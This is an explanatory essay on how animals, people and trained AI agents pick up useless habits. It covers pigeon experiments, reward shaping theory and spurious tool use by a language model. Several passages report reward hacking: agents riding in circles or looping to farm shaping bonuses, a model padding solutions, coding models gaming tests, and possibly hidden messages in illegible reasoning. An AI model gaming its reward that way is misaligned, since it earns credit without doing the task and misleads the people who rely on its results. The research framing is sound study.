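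### Asking a pigeon what it had caused

Peter Killeen doubted that animals were as bad at detecting causes as Skinner's birds seemed to be. For *Superstition: A Matter of Bias, Not Detectability* (1978), he trained four pigeons to report whether they had caused a change in front of them. Valente (1981) describes the procedure in *Temporal Influences on the Perception of Causality in Pigeons*. A bird pecked a lit key in the middle of a panel while a computer generated imaginary pecks at the same rate. Every peck, real or imaginary, had a 5% chance of turning off the middle key and lighting one on each side. The bird then earned food by pecking the right-hand key if its own peck had caused the change, or the left-hand key if the computer had. A wrong choice brought a brief blackout.

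The changes looked identical whatever their cause, so the pigeons could tell them apart only by timing. A change caused by a peck came immediately after it, whereas a change made by the computer usually came a little later. Using this difference, the pigeons answered correctly 80% to 90% of the time. They were more likely to claim to have caused a change when it came soon after a peck, and when Killeen gave more food for correct claims than for correct denials.

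A bird can get more food by claiming to have caused more changes than it did. Suppose a change comes so soon after a peck that there is a 40% chance the bird caused it. If either correct answer earns one portion of food, claiming the change yields 0.4 portions on average and denying it yields 0.6. If a correct claim earns two portions and a correct denial still earns one, claiming yields 0.8, so the bird should claim the change even though it probably did not cause it. Killeen concluded that an animal can detect causes well and still behave superstitiously because the rewards bias it.

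Valente made the task harder for seven pigeons by delaying the effect of their pecks by half a second to four seconds. Each bird used a rough cutoff, attributing a change to its own peck if the gap was short but not if it was long. The birds that adjusted their cutoffs most to the delay got the most answers right.

Killeen's pigeons judged a change of lights, however, while Skinner's would have had to judge the arrival of food. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, repeated the experiment with six pigeons and varied the event. The birds were fairly accurate when the key went dark, less accurate after a three-second blackout, and close to chance after three seconds of food. Extra training did not help much. Eating may have disrupted their memory of what they had just done, or turned them away from the key they were about to choose.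 Killeen's conclusion therefore seems least secure for food, the event that mattered in Skinner's experiment. It is also hard to apply to a policy-gradient update, which involves no judgement about what caused a reward.

### A bet that usually loses

Beck and Forstmeier (2007) argued that superstition is an inevitable by-product of learning well. Scientific American's *Why Do Superstitions Persist among Seemingly Rational People?* explains that, in their analysis, a learner can make two mistakes: believing in a false cause or missing a real one. Accepting weaker evidence makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely. If missing a real cause is much more harmful, for example because the cause is a poisonous plant, the learner should accept weak evidence and put up with some superstitions.

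Foster and Kokko (2009) modelled a similar choice as a wager. Mills (2011), in *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*, illustrates it with a mouse that dives underground when it hears a rustle, which might be a cat or only the wind. Say that each dive costs the mouse 1 unit of food, that 3% of rustles are cats, and that escaping a cat is worth 50 units. The average gain from a dive is

0.03 × 50 − 1 = 0.5

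Over 100 rustles, the mouse loses 100 units by diving and saves 150, even though 97 of its dives achieve nothing. Diving is worthwhile whenever the chance of a cat is above 1 in 50.

It is debatable whether a mouse that dives for cover at every rustle is superstitious. Diving sometimes saves its life, so across all rustles, diving raises its chance of survival. The dives are useless only when the wind caused the rustle, and the mouse can't tell when that is. If it learned to distinguish wind in a tree from a cat in the grass, it would have no reason to keep diving when it heard the wind. Similarly, a robot might turn before every box because turning helps with the few that have a damaged side facing away from it.

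The mouse can make this bet without holding any false belief. It could know that only 3% of rustles come from cats and still dive every time. McKay and Efferson point out that error management theory, an influential account of such biases in evolutionary psychology, makes the stronger claim that the beliefs themselves may be systematically distorted, and that the distortion can be adaptive if it produces the cautious behaviour. A policy that stores only action probabilities has no separate belief to distort, so for the robot the question is whether turning is a good bet.

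The evidence for an inborn bias towards crediting one's own actions is mixed. Gomes-Ng and colleagues found that their pigeons had no general tendency to credit events to their own actions. The birds preferred the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for. Students in the later experiment, who judged whether their clicks had gained or lost them points, did show a bias towards crediting their own actions. It was stronger among the 187 students who were best at telling what they had caused than among the other 184. This supports Killeen's distinction between detecting causes and being biased, at least in people.

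### When to skip the ritual

The 3% in the mouse's wager is how often cats come. A learner's uncertainty about whether an action ever works differs from that frequency because the learner can reduce it by trying something else.

Suppose an animal performs a small ritual before each meal. The ritual uses up 1 unit of value and the meal provides 50. The animal assigns a 3% chance that the meal never comes without the ritual, and a 97% chance that it always comes anyway. If there will be only one meal, the ritual is worth performing, because it leaves the animal with 49 units, while skipping it gives an average of 0.97 × 50 = 48.5.

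With two meals, it is better to skip the ritual once and see what happens:

| Plan | First meal | Second meal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform the ritual both times | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| Skip it once, then resume only if no meal came | 48.5 | 49.97 | 98.47 |

The test leaves the animal half a unit worse off on average at the first meal but almost a full unit better off at the second, because by then the animal will usually have learned that it can stop.

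If the ritual uses up only 0.1 units, skipping it as a test loses 1.4 units on average at the first meal and gains only 0.097 at each later one. The test is worthwhile only if at least 15 more meals will follow. If the ritual uses up nothing, even a perfectly rational animal has no reason to find out whether it works.

Mills describes a fuller model by Abbott and Sherratt (2011). The animal faces something like two slot machines, one familiar and one not, and on each trial it can choose either the one that looks best or the one that would teach it most. Abbott and Sherratt calculated the best strategy and found that superstitions were more likely when their drawbacks were small relative to the expected benefit, and when the animal's earlier beliefs favoured them. With more trials, an animal that started out convinced tended to discover its mistake, but a sceptical one could meet enough lucky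 coincidences to start believing.

These models are a good argument for the behaviour in an animal with few chances to learn, but a weaker one for a policy that trains on hundreds of thousands of attempts, especially if the habit has a downside. Real outcomes are noisier than the meals in the example. If a tenth of the robot's deliveries fail anyway, it would learn little from skipping the turn once. But a few thousand comparable attempts with and without the turn would be enough to tell whether it made much difference, so noise justifies only a limited amount of repetition.

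The usual training methods don't follow the best strategy. A policy-gradient update never makes the robot skip a turn to learn from it. The robot skips turns only when the policy happens to sample another action, which becomes rare once turning is nearly certain, so it can keep turning long after a rational learner would have tested whether turning helps. Abbott and Sherratt found that habits are more likely when they do little harm. This probably holds for trained agents too, but for a simpler reason: training only weakly discourages a habit that barely lowers the reward.

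### Something to do while waiting

Other supposedly useless behaviours may have benefits that nobody has noticed. A ritual might help people by calming them, for example. Scientific American describes a 2018 experiment with 114 participants, some of whom faced an interview and a mental arithmetic test in front of judges. Those given a pen said to bring luck felt less anxious than those given an ordinary one. They also rated their own performance more highly, but this doesn't show that they performed better.

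An animal's idle activities could help it time a delay. Laties, Weiss and Weiss (1969), in *Further Observations on Overt "Mediating" Behavior and the Discrimination of Time*, studied rats that earned food by pressing a lever, but only if they had waited long enough since the last press. Some rats began nibbling pieces of wood during the wait. The rats earned more food once they had developed a side activity like this, and less when the experimenters prevented it. Although the nibbling did not affect the apparatus, it changed when the rats pressed the lever and therefore how much food they earned.

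This doesn't prove that the rats used the nibbling as a clock, because nibbling might simply have kept them away from the lever. Another set of rat experiments, which Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarises, favours that explanation. No pattern in the timing or order of the rats' side activities predicted when they would press. The rats pressed more often only when the experimenters removed all the materials for these activities and also made the rats stay near the lever and food tray. Any one activity was enough to prevent the increase. That fits a distraction better than a clock, which should depend on what the rat does and for how long.

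In a further experiment, the rats had a signal to guide them. Removing the side activities then had little effect on their pressing, as expected if the activities mattered mainly when the rats had to judge the wait themselves.

The same question arises for the agents in *Invest* that walked to a far corner while a banker held their money. An agent that chooses its actions from the current screen alone can't count time steps, but it can see where it is standing. It could therefore use its position on the way to the corner to estimate how long ago it had invested, which would make the coming payment easier to predict. This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to train new agents with a countdown on the screen. If they stopped walking to the corner, that would support the explanation; otherwise, the habit would need another cause.

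Even a working clock would have helped these agents only while they were learning, since the walk cost them points afterwards.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Language models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes produce reasoning that readers can't understand. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models, focusing on training that rewards the outcome instead of individual steps. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave a coherent final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were notably easier to read.

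Accuracy fell by 53% when the experimenters cut the reasoning at a set threshold of legibility, which suggests that the gibberish was useful. Illegible text was also more common on harder questions, which fits the idea that it helps the models with difficult work. The paper still lists "vestigial tokens" (leftovers of training) and hidden messages among its possible explanations.

Illegible reasoning may help a model because of its length rather than its wording. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more calculation before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace written reasoning. Cutting illegible passages shortens the reasoning, so the drop in accuracy might come from the lost length.

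A model that has always written a certain kind of text before answering may do badly without it because the change is unfamiliar, even if a model trained from the start without such text would do just as well. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam et al., 2026) avoided this problem by training models from scratch, some on correct reasoning steps from a formal solver and others on steps unrelated to the problem they accompanied. The models trained on unrelated steps solved problems about as well as the others, and did better on problems unlike those in training.

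Models trained on correct steps clearly outperformed models trained on solutions alone, so intermediate text apparently helped, though its meaning contributed little. These models learned by imitation. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained models with GRPO, the method used in the coin-flip experiments. The models solved more problems, but their reasoning steps became no more valid. Reward can evidently improve answers without improving the reasoning that seems to lead to them.

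Some written reasoning does appear to have little effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine reports that a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps leading open models wrote had minimal causal impact on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. This is compatible with the 53% drop, because a sentence's readability doesn't determine whether it affects the answer. The researchers Quanta interviewed, including critics of AI reasoning, agreed that weaknesses found in smaller open models might not appear in the newest commercial ones.

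A process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, would give low scores to gibberish that helps the model being trained reach the answer and high scores to correct statements that contribute nothing. Training on those scores could make the reasoning easier to read while removing some of the steps that helped.

### A taboo on harmless berries

A useless rule can also benefit a group while its members are learning. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster and colleagues trained several agents together in a simulated world where they gathered berries. One kind was poisonous, but the harm was delayed, so the agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. The rewards came from the simulation's rules, not from a learned model.

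The agents avoided the poison better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished them for it. Punishment came sooner than illness, which made credit assignment easier. Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry, and the group's overall returns went up even though this rule protected nobody. The agents had more violations to punish, so they got more practice at enforcement and became better at enforcing the taboo on the poison.

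The benefit of refusing a harmless berry appeared in the returns of the whole group, and it came through the training of other agents. Watching a single agent refuse the berry would not reveal it, and neither would a test that made one trained agent eat the berry.

The result is a reason to check for wider effects before calling a behaviour useless, but it gives little reason to think that seemingly useless habits usually help. Köster and colleagues introduced the taboo themselves rather than finding it among habits the agents had picked up by accident, most of which would presumably provide no useful practice. The benefit also depended on the agents still having something to learn. Once they reliably enforce the rule about poison, a ban on good food has only drawbacks.

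### What would go wrong without the turn?

People can always propose a hidden function for a behaviour, and propose another if the first one fails. A proposal becomes useful when it predicts what will go wrong without the behaviour. For example, if the warehouse robot turns to get a second view of the aisle, blocking the turn should hurt its performance more when a box is partly hidden than when it is in plain sight.

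The earlier test, with 200 pick-ups with the turn and 200 without, found a difference in success of only 0.01. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.05 to +0.07, so the turn might prevent as many as seven failures in every 100 pick-ups. If a delivery is worth 50 and each turn subtracts 0.1, even a true difference of 0.01 would be worth 0.5, five times what the turn subtracts. The test rules out a large benefit, but not one large enough to justify the turn.

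If deliveries instead fell sharply when the engineers blocked the turn, the robot might just be reaching for boxes from an angle it had never practised. The engineers would have to let it practise without the turn before concluding that the turn had been useful.

The engineers might also be measuring the wrong thing. The operators who recorded the demonstrations turned the robot around to keep its cable from tangling. If the robot still has a cable, 200 pick-ups may be too few for it to tangle, and the number of delivered boxes would not change until it did. The engineers could check by running the robot for a full shift without the turns and then inspecting the cable. If the robot now runs on a battery, they can rule out this explanation.

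## Does a denser reward cause these habits or prevent them?

If the warehouse engineers find that the turn serves no purpose, they could switch off the progress score and reward only delivered boxes. They could instead score the robot more often. Frequent scores shorten the delay between an action and the reward it earns, so fewer idle movements share the credit. But they also create more chances for an idle movement to coincide with a reward and for the scorer to make a mistake.

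### Six small rewards instead of one

Suppose a delivery takes 60 actions and earns one reward at the end. If the robot fumbles the box at step 55, a turn at step 10 loses as much credit as the fumble does. Now suppose the engineers split the reward into six parts, one for each stretch of ten actions, and the training method credits an action only with the part for its own stretch. The fumble then no longer affects the turn's credit. If the six parts vary independently and by the same amount, the standard deviation of the turn's credit falls by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, and chance drift slows accordingly.

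This works only if each of the six rewards varies less than the single reward they replace. Otherwise the turn gets as much random credit as before. The training method also has to use the timing of the rewards, and many methods don't. *FLARE* (2026) trains coding agents with a learned model that scores their steps, but it adds up the scores and gives the whole attempt a single credit. It still did better than a reward for the final result alone on all four of its benchmarks, by 2.80 points on one of them. Sharper credit for individual steps can't explain that gain. A likelier reason is that the step scores distinguish between failed attempts, whereas a reward for the final result gives them all 0.

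Partial credit can make a large difference when success is rare. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a model solved one competition problem in 3.92% of attempts before training. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. When a language-model judge also gave credit for reaching any of five key steps in a known solution, the success rate rose to 92.2%. The experimenters built that reward for a single problem, so it was about as accurate as a learned dense reward is likely to be. But in a simpler task, reproducing a film quotation, they used a formula that gave partial credit for near misses, and a model that already produced the quotation fairly often ended up less exact than it did with an all-or-nothing reward.

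Gains in ordinary programming tasks are smaller. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) compared a reward of 0 or 1 with a graded reward that was based on test results rather than learned. The graded reward did better in all twelve comparisons, by 0.03 to 2.36 points.

All of these experiments measured task success, which can rise even as a model pads its solutions more. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did measure unwanted behaviour, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They found that rewarding a coding model for each test it passed, instead of only for passing them all, made a negligible difference to how much it hacked its reward by the end of training.

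### More rewards, more chances to go wrong

Skinner's feeding experiments support the view that denser rewards cause these habits. When food came every minute, it had about a 3% chance of arriving within two seconds after an idle movement. When food came every 15 seconds, the chance was about 13%, and Skinner found the shorter interval much more effective at producing habits.

A learned reward can also be wrong about a step. A sensor in the crate detects only whether the box has arrived, so a turn can't affect its reading without affecting the delivery. A progress score computed from camera images can change with every movement. Say the robot has 50 kinds of idle movement available, and there is a 2% chance for each that the scorer consistently rates it too highly. The chance that at least one of them earns undeserved reward is

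1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

Training then has a good chance of finding the movement that earns undeserved reward. The robot may also be able to collect that reward repeatedly, while a score for the finished attempt comes only once. The maths model lengthened a solution from 19 steps to 39 because its reward formula made extra steps worthwhile.

These errors can also occur without a dense reward. OpenAI's chat models picked up their habit of mentioning goblins from a reward for whole answers. In both cases, the reward depended on how the agent worked or wrote, and not only on whether it succeeded. Dense rewards nearly always depend on this, because there is usually no finished result to check halfway through a task.

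### Crediting a useless drug

People make a related mistake when good outcomes are common. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, showed students the records of patients with an invented disease, some of whom had taken an invented drug. In each set of 48 patients, 36 took the drug and 27 of them recovered. Of the 12 who took nothing, 9 recovered. The contingency is therefore zero:

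ΔP = 27/36 − 9/12 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0

Even so, people in such experiments tend to rate the drug as effective, and they rate it more highly when more patients recover, whether or not those patients took it. Psychologists call this the outcome-density effect. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021), in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, note that ratings also rise when more patients take the drug. A robot that turns before every pick-up and nearly always succeeds would meet both conditions.

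One explanation uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of how animals and people learn associations. Each possible cause has a strength V, which changes after every patient by

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

λ is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not, and ΣV is the total strength of all the causes present. The term in brackets is the surprise, meaning how far the outcome differed from what the learner expected. The learning rates α and β depend on how noticeable the cause and the outcome are, respectively. The drug is present only for patients who take it, while the background, meaning everything else about the situation, is present for every patient.

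In a simulation, Barberia and colleagues set α to 0.4 for the drug and 0.2 for the background, with β at 0.6. The drug therefore gains 0.24 times the surprise and the background 0.12 times. Suppose that the first three patients take the drug and the fourth does not. Replacing λ with the recovery rate gives the average strengths over many random sequences:

| After patient | Drug taken? | Drug, 75% recover | Background, 75% recover | Drug, 25% recover | Background, 25% recover |
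|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 4 | No | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

For the second patient in the 75% case, the expected outcome is already 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27. The average surprise is 0.75 − 0.27 = 0.48, which adds 0.24 × 0.48, or about 0.12, to the drug's strength. The drug does nothing in either case, but its strength ends up three times as high when recovery is three times as common.

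According to the rule, the mistake is temporary. Patients who take nothing gradually raise the strength of the background to 0.75. For patients who take the drug, the two strengths together must also come to 0.75, which leaves nothing for the drug. (People given six times as many patients still rated it about as highly.)

The baseline is reinforcement learning's counterpart to the background. Both represent what would have happened anyway, and both take time to learn. If the robot's progress score is positive at most steps and its estimated baseline starts near zero, early training will credit whatever the robot happens to be doing, and a higher average score will make these updates larger.

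The comparison is limited because the rule stores a strength only for taking the drug, so the early error always favours the drug. But a policy update can strengthen "no turn" as easily as "turn", so frequent reward increases the robot's random drift without biasing it towards turning. Dense reward also differs from frequent reward, because a score can arrive at every step and still average zero, so the baseline doesn't have to rise to match it.

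### The bicycle that went in circles

In the best-known failure of a dense reward, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first attempts, a hand-written rule rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

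Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100. Every move subtracts 1, and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back earns

(−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1

The agent can repeat this any number of times, and after a little over a hundred repetitions it has earned more than it would have by going to the goal. If moving back also subtracts the bonus of 3, the round trip earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no bonus.

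Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general theorem. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, which is a number for every state, such as the estimated progress of the job. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With a discount factor γ, a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, so later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the task.

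The warehouse robot's turn shows why. Suppose the scorer estimates progress at 0.40 when the robot faces the shelf, 0.55 after a quarter turn, 0.30 after a half turn, 0.35 after three quarters, and 0.40 again when the robot is back where it started. The 0.55 is a mistake. With γ = 1, the four rewards are

(0.55 − 0.40) + (0.30 − 0.55) + (0.35 − 0.30) + (0.40 − 0.35) = 0

Every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For any sequence of n steps, the sum telescopes to

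[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

After a full turn on the spot, sₙ is the same state as s₀, so the total is zero no matter how wrong the scorer was. If the engineers rewarded only the increases, as with the bicycle, the agent would earn 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.25 for each turn.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this kind of increases-only bonus. Their agents had to cross a small grid to reach a goal while seeing only a few squares around them. All the shaping rewards came from measured distances, not a learned model. None of the 20 agents with the increases-only bonus learned the task. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares could earn about as much reward as reaching the goal.

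### Small print about discounting and endings

When γ is below 1, a full turn no longer earns exactly nothing at the time. Each step adds an extra (γ − 1)Φ(s′), which for the robot's turn with γ = 0.99 comes to

−0.01 × (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.40) = −0.016

That is a small penalty. But if the engineers subtracted 1 from every potential, so that it measured the remaining work as a negative number, the same turn would earn a bonus of 0.024. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that their agents received such a bonus for turning or bumping into a wall. The best policy remains the same, because the discounted shaping rewards over a complete attempt add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes.

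Leaving γ out of the formula would be worse. *Robo-Dopamine* notes that, with discounting, rewarding the increase in progress encourages a robot to stay in high-progress states instead of finishing. The terms in the sum no longer cancel, and the robot in effect receives a reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every step it spends in a state. With γ = 0.99, a robot holding a box just above the crate, at an estimated progress of 0.9, would receive 0.009 for each step it kept holding the box.

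The total shaping reward over an attempt is independent of the route only if the potential is zero where the attempt ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0, the first ending earns 1,000 in total and the second earns 110. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the second ending earn more, as it should.

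Some designers of learned rewards now follow these rules. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to estimate a robot's progress and uses the estimate as a potential, which is set to zero in final states. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model to supply the potential, and notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. This makes the approach attractive when the scorer might overrate a turn.

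### What the theorem doesn't promise

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best. If turning has no effect on deliveries and isn't penalised, a policy that turns and one that doesn't are equally good, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the robot will learn. Potential-based shaping can therefore keep turning from earning extra reward, but the robot may still learn to turn by chance.

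Potential-based shaping can also slow learning if the potentials are wrong. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied learners that store an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. He proved that adding shaping rewards has the same effect on such a learner as adding the potentials to its initial estimates. Wrong potentials are therefore equivalent to wrong initial estimates, which experience can correct, but the agent may act on them for a long time first.

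The timing of the rewards can also cause trouble. If the scorer uses earlier frames as well as the current one, the robot may turn and face the shelf again with an estimated progress of 0.42 instead of 0.40. The earlier frames make this a slightly different state, so the turn earns 0.02. Later rewards must offset this 0.02 by the end of the attempt, but a training method that credits actions mainly with the next few rewards could strengthen the turn and penalise some useful action near the end. An accurate estimate of future reward would correct for this, but the robot has to learn that estimate, which may be poor early in training.

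Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that agents with correct potential-based rewards can still learn very differently. In a version of the task with a line of lava across the grid, a potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. Lava had a potential of zero because it ended the attempt, while the squares around it had negative potentials. Halfway to the goal, the agent therefore received a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward.

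On another grid, with a wall instead of lava, some agents got stuck in loops and never learned the task, even though their reward used the shortest-route potential. The loops still appeared when the experimenters shifted the potential so that standing still earned a small penalty instead of a small bonus, which suggests that the bonus alone doesn't explain them.

Many learned rewards are not potential-based. A model fitted to human preferences usually produces a separate reward for each step, and nothing makes those rewards cancel out when the agent loops back to an earlier state. The same is true of most process reward models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar point about reward rules written by language models, and warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer attempts.

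Giving up the guarantee can also be deliberate. Under potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero, two failed attempts from the same starting point earn the same total reward, even if one nearly succeeded. A method that credits whole attempts by their totals, as GRPO usually does, therefore can't favour the one that came closer. *Tev* (2026), which rewards agents for progress on long computer tasks, keeps the final progress in the total for this reason. It ensures that any successful attempt still outscores any failed one, but failed attempts score higher for whatever its measure counts as progress.

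### Searching the web for a sum

One experiment used a dense learned reward to remove a useless habit. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that could search the web or run Python code. They used 500 factual questions, where searching tends to help, and 500 mathematics problems, which suit Python. The main reward was sparse, with a value of 1 if a judge model classified the final answer as matching the known one, and 0 otherwise.

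In each training run, Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant cue to every factual question or to every mathematics problem. Three cues were somewhat associated with searching: a line naming a web index as the source, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The other three suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the line that begins a Python script, and a tag reading "CODE". After training, they gave the model the same questions with and without the cue.

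The model had learned to search when it saw a search-related cue, even on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions, it searched on 40.1% of problems with the web-index line and 0.9% without the line. On the harder DeepMath problems, the rates were 22.6% with the line and 2.7% without. The other two search-related cues added between 7.7 and 21.7 percentage points. The behaviour is comparable to that of Morse and Skinner's pigeons, which pecked faster or slower under an irrelevant blue light, although here the experimenters had built in the coincidence.

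The extra searches could easily go unnoticed, because accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index line and 84.4% without it. The instruction about answer tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, but it is not clear that the searches themselves caused the drop.

Cues that suggested programming did not have the same effect. When the experimenters attached them to the mathematics problems, the model did not start running noticeably more Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suspected this was because the model had barely improved at mathematics. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on new factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on DeepMath. If using Python doesn't lead to more reward, training is unlikely to strengthen its use, with or without a cue.

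To check this, the researchers swapped the cues. Search-related cues on mathematics problems again did not meaningfully increase Python use. Programming cues on factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, increased useless searching by at most 3.5 points. A cue therefore seems to cause useless tool calls only when the model has learned the tool well and the cue has some natural association with it.

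The habit also depended on how reliably the cue went with searching. For the answer-tag instruction, the experimenters varied the share of cued training questions that called for a search:

| Share of cued questions that called for a search | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
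| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect nearly disappears between 80% and 70%. Each row comes from a single training run with one cue, so this apparent threshold might be somewhere else in another run. Still, a minority of counterexamples was enough to nearly remove the effect, which is encouraging.

Yang and colleagues then added a dense reward. A judge model assessed whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool used in each call. Each call judged unnecessary received a penalty of 0.5, so a correct answer with one needless search scored 0.5 instead of 1, and one with two scored 0. Necessary calls received no bonus, so the model could not raise its score by making more of them. After training with this penalty, the search-related cues increased searching on the mathematics problems by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy there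 stayed about the same or improved.

The published results with the penalty cover only mathematics, where searching fell to almost zero with or without the cue. The model may have learned to judge when a search was necessary, or simply to search less. Measuring how often it searches on factual questions that require a search would help distinguish between these explanations.

The timing of the penalty probably had little to do with its success. The method added the penalties to the reward for the answer and credited the attempt with the total, much as *FLARE* did with its step scores, so a single deduction at the end for all the needless searches would have given the same result. The improvement came from measuring whether each search was necessary, which the original reward did not account for.

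### Choosing a score for the robot

For the warehouse robot, what the score measures therefore matters more than how often the robot is scored. Scoring each movement could discourage the turn if the scorer has learned what happens when the robot skips it. But if the scorer has only learned which movements accompany success, it may reward the turn, and scoring more often gives it more chances to do so.

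If the engineers can't get a scorer that reliable, they can still prevent repeated turning from accumulating reward. The potential-based form does this even when the scorer is wrong about individual images, but it helps only if the training method takes the timing of rewards into account. Such a method also needs a good baseline, particularly if the score is usually positive. If the method uses only the total reward for each attempt, potential-based progress scores would add nothing, and the engineers might as well reward only delivered boxes, provided the robot already delivers enough of them to learn from.

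## Do the habits fade with further training?

The warehouse engineers could leave the turn alone and keep training the robot. The Rescorla-Wagner rule implies that a useless action loses its undeserved credit as evidence accumulates. On Skinner's account, however, a habit can sustain itself, because an animal that does something often will often be doing it when food arrives. His hopping pigeon hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped, but the robot's situation is different because its reward keeps coming whether or not it turns. In the closest animal tests, food continues but no longer depends on the behaviour.

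The disagreement is about superstition in the strict sense. If turning raises the progress score, more training on the same score will strengthen the habit.

### Pigeons whose food became free

When Timberlake and Lucas trained two pigeons to peck a wall and two to turn in circles, both movements declined once the food no longer depended on them. The free food came about every 15 seconds, the same rate at which the birds had been earning it, so the habits had a fair chance to persist. Pecking fell to almost nothing. The birds that had learned to turn still walked about more than the others and more often stood to one side of the hopper, but Timberlake and Lucas had not observed them with free food before training, so it is hard to tell whether training caused the difference.

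In *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) first gave three pigeons free food every 15 seconds, and the birds took up the familiar stepping and bobbing by the feeder wall. The birds then had to earn the food with a movement none of them had made before, raising the head into an invisible sphere, 3 centimetres across, near the back of the cage. A computer tracked their heads through two cameras. Finally, the researchers made the food free again for 20 to 33 sessions, or roughly 1,200 to 2,000 meals.

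At first the birds kept going to the sphere. In the second or third session they abruptly went back to the feeder wall, then alternated between the two patterns for a while. Eventually they combined them, heading towards the sphere after each meal and returning to the wall several seconds before the next. Two birds did this reliably. In the third bird, the trained movement had almost vanished by session 18 but partly recovered afterwards.

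The habit therefore disappeared from the part of the interval just before food but persisted just after food. Eldridge and colleagues point out that a bird near the feeder gets its food sooner, which favours staying by the wall at the end of the interval. The trip towards the sphere regularly came before the wall behaviour, which came before food, so the food could have maintained the whole sequence. Catania and Cutts had explained presses on a useless button in the same way. When the food stopped altogether, both the trip and the wall behaviour disappeared, in one bird within a single session. This suggests that food had been maintaining the trip as well, though the evidence comes from only three birds.

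The result may also help explain why pecking persisted in earlier experiments. Timberlake and Lucas suspected that those birds had developed wall behaviour too, but that nobody noticed because the equipment recorded only pecks. A trained habit can evidently last a long time alongside the behaviour that replaces it. The robot's turn might persist too if it comes at a point in the delivery when no other action would be more useful.

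### More evidence, same belief

People can keep a false belief even after learning facts that contradict it. Barberia and colleagues asked 75 students to rate a useless drug after seeing 48 patients, and another 75 after seeing 288. The ratings were about the same, averaging 55 out of 100 in the second group. The statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference between the groups.

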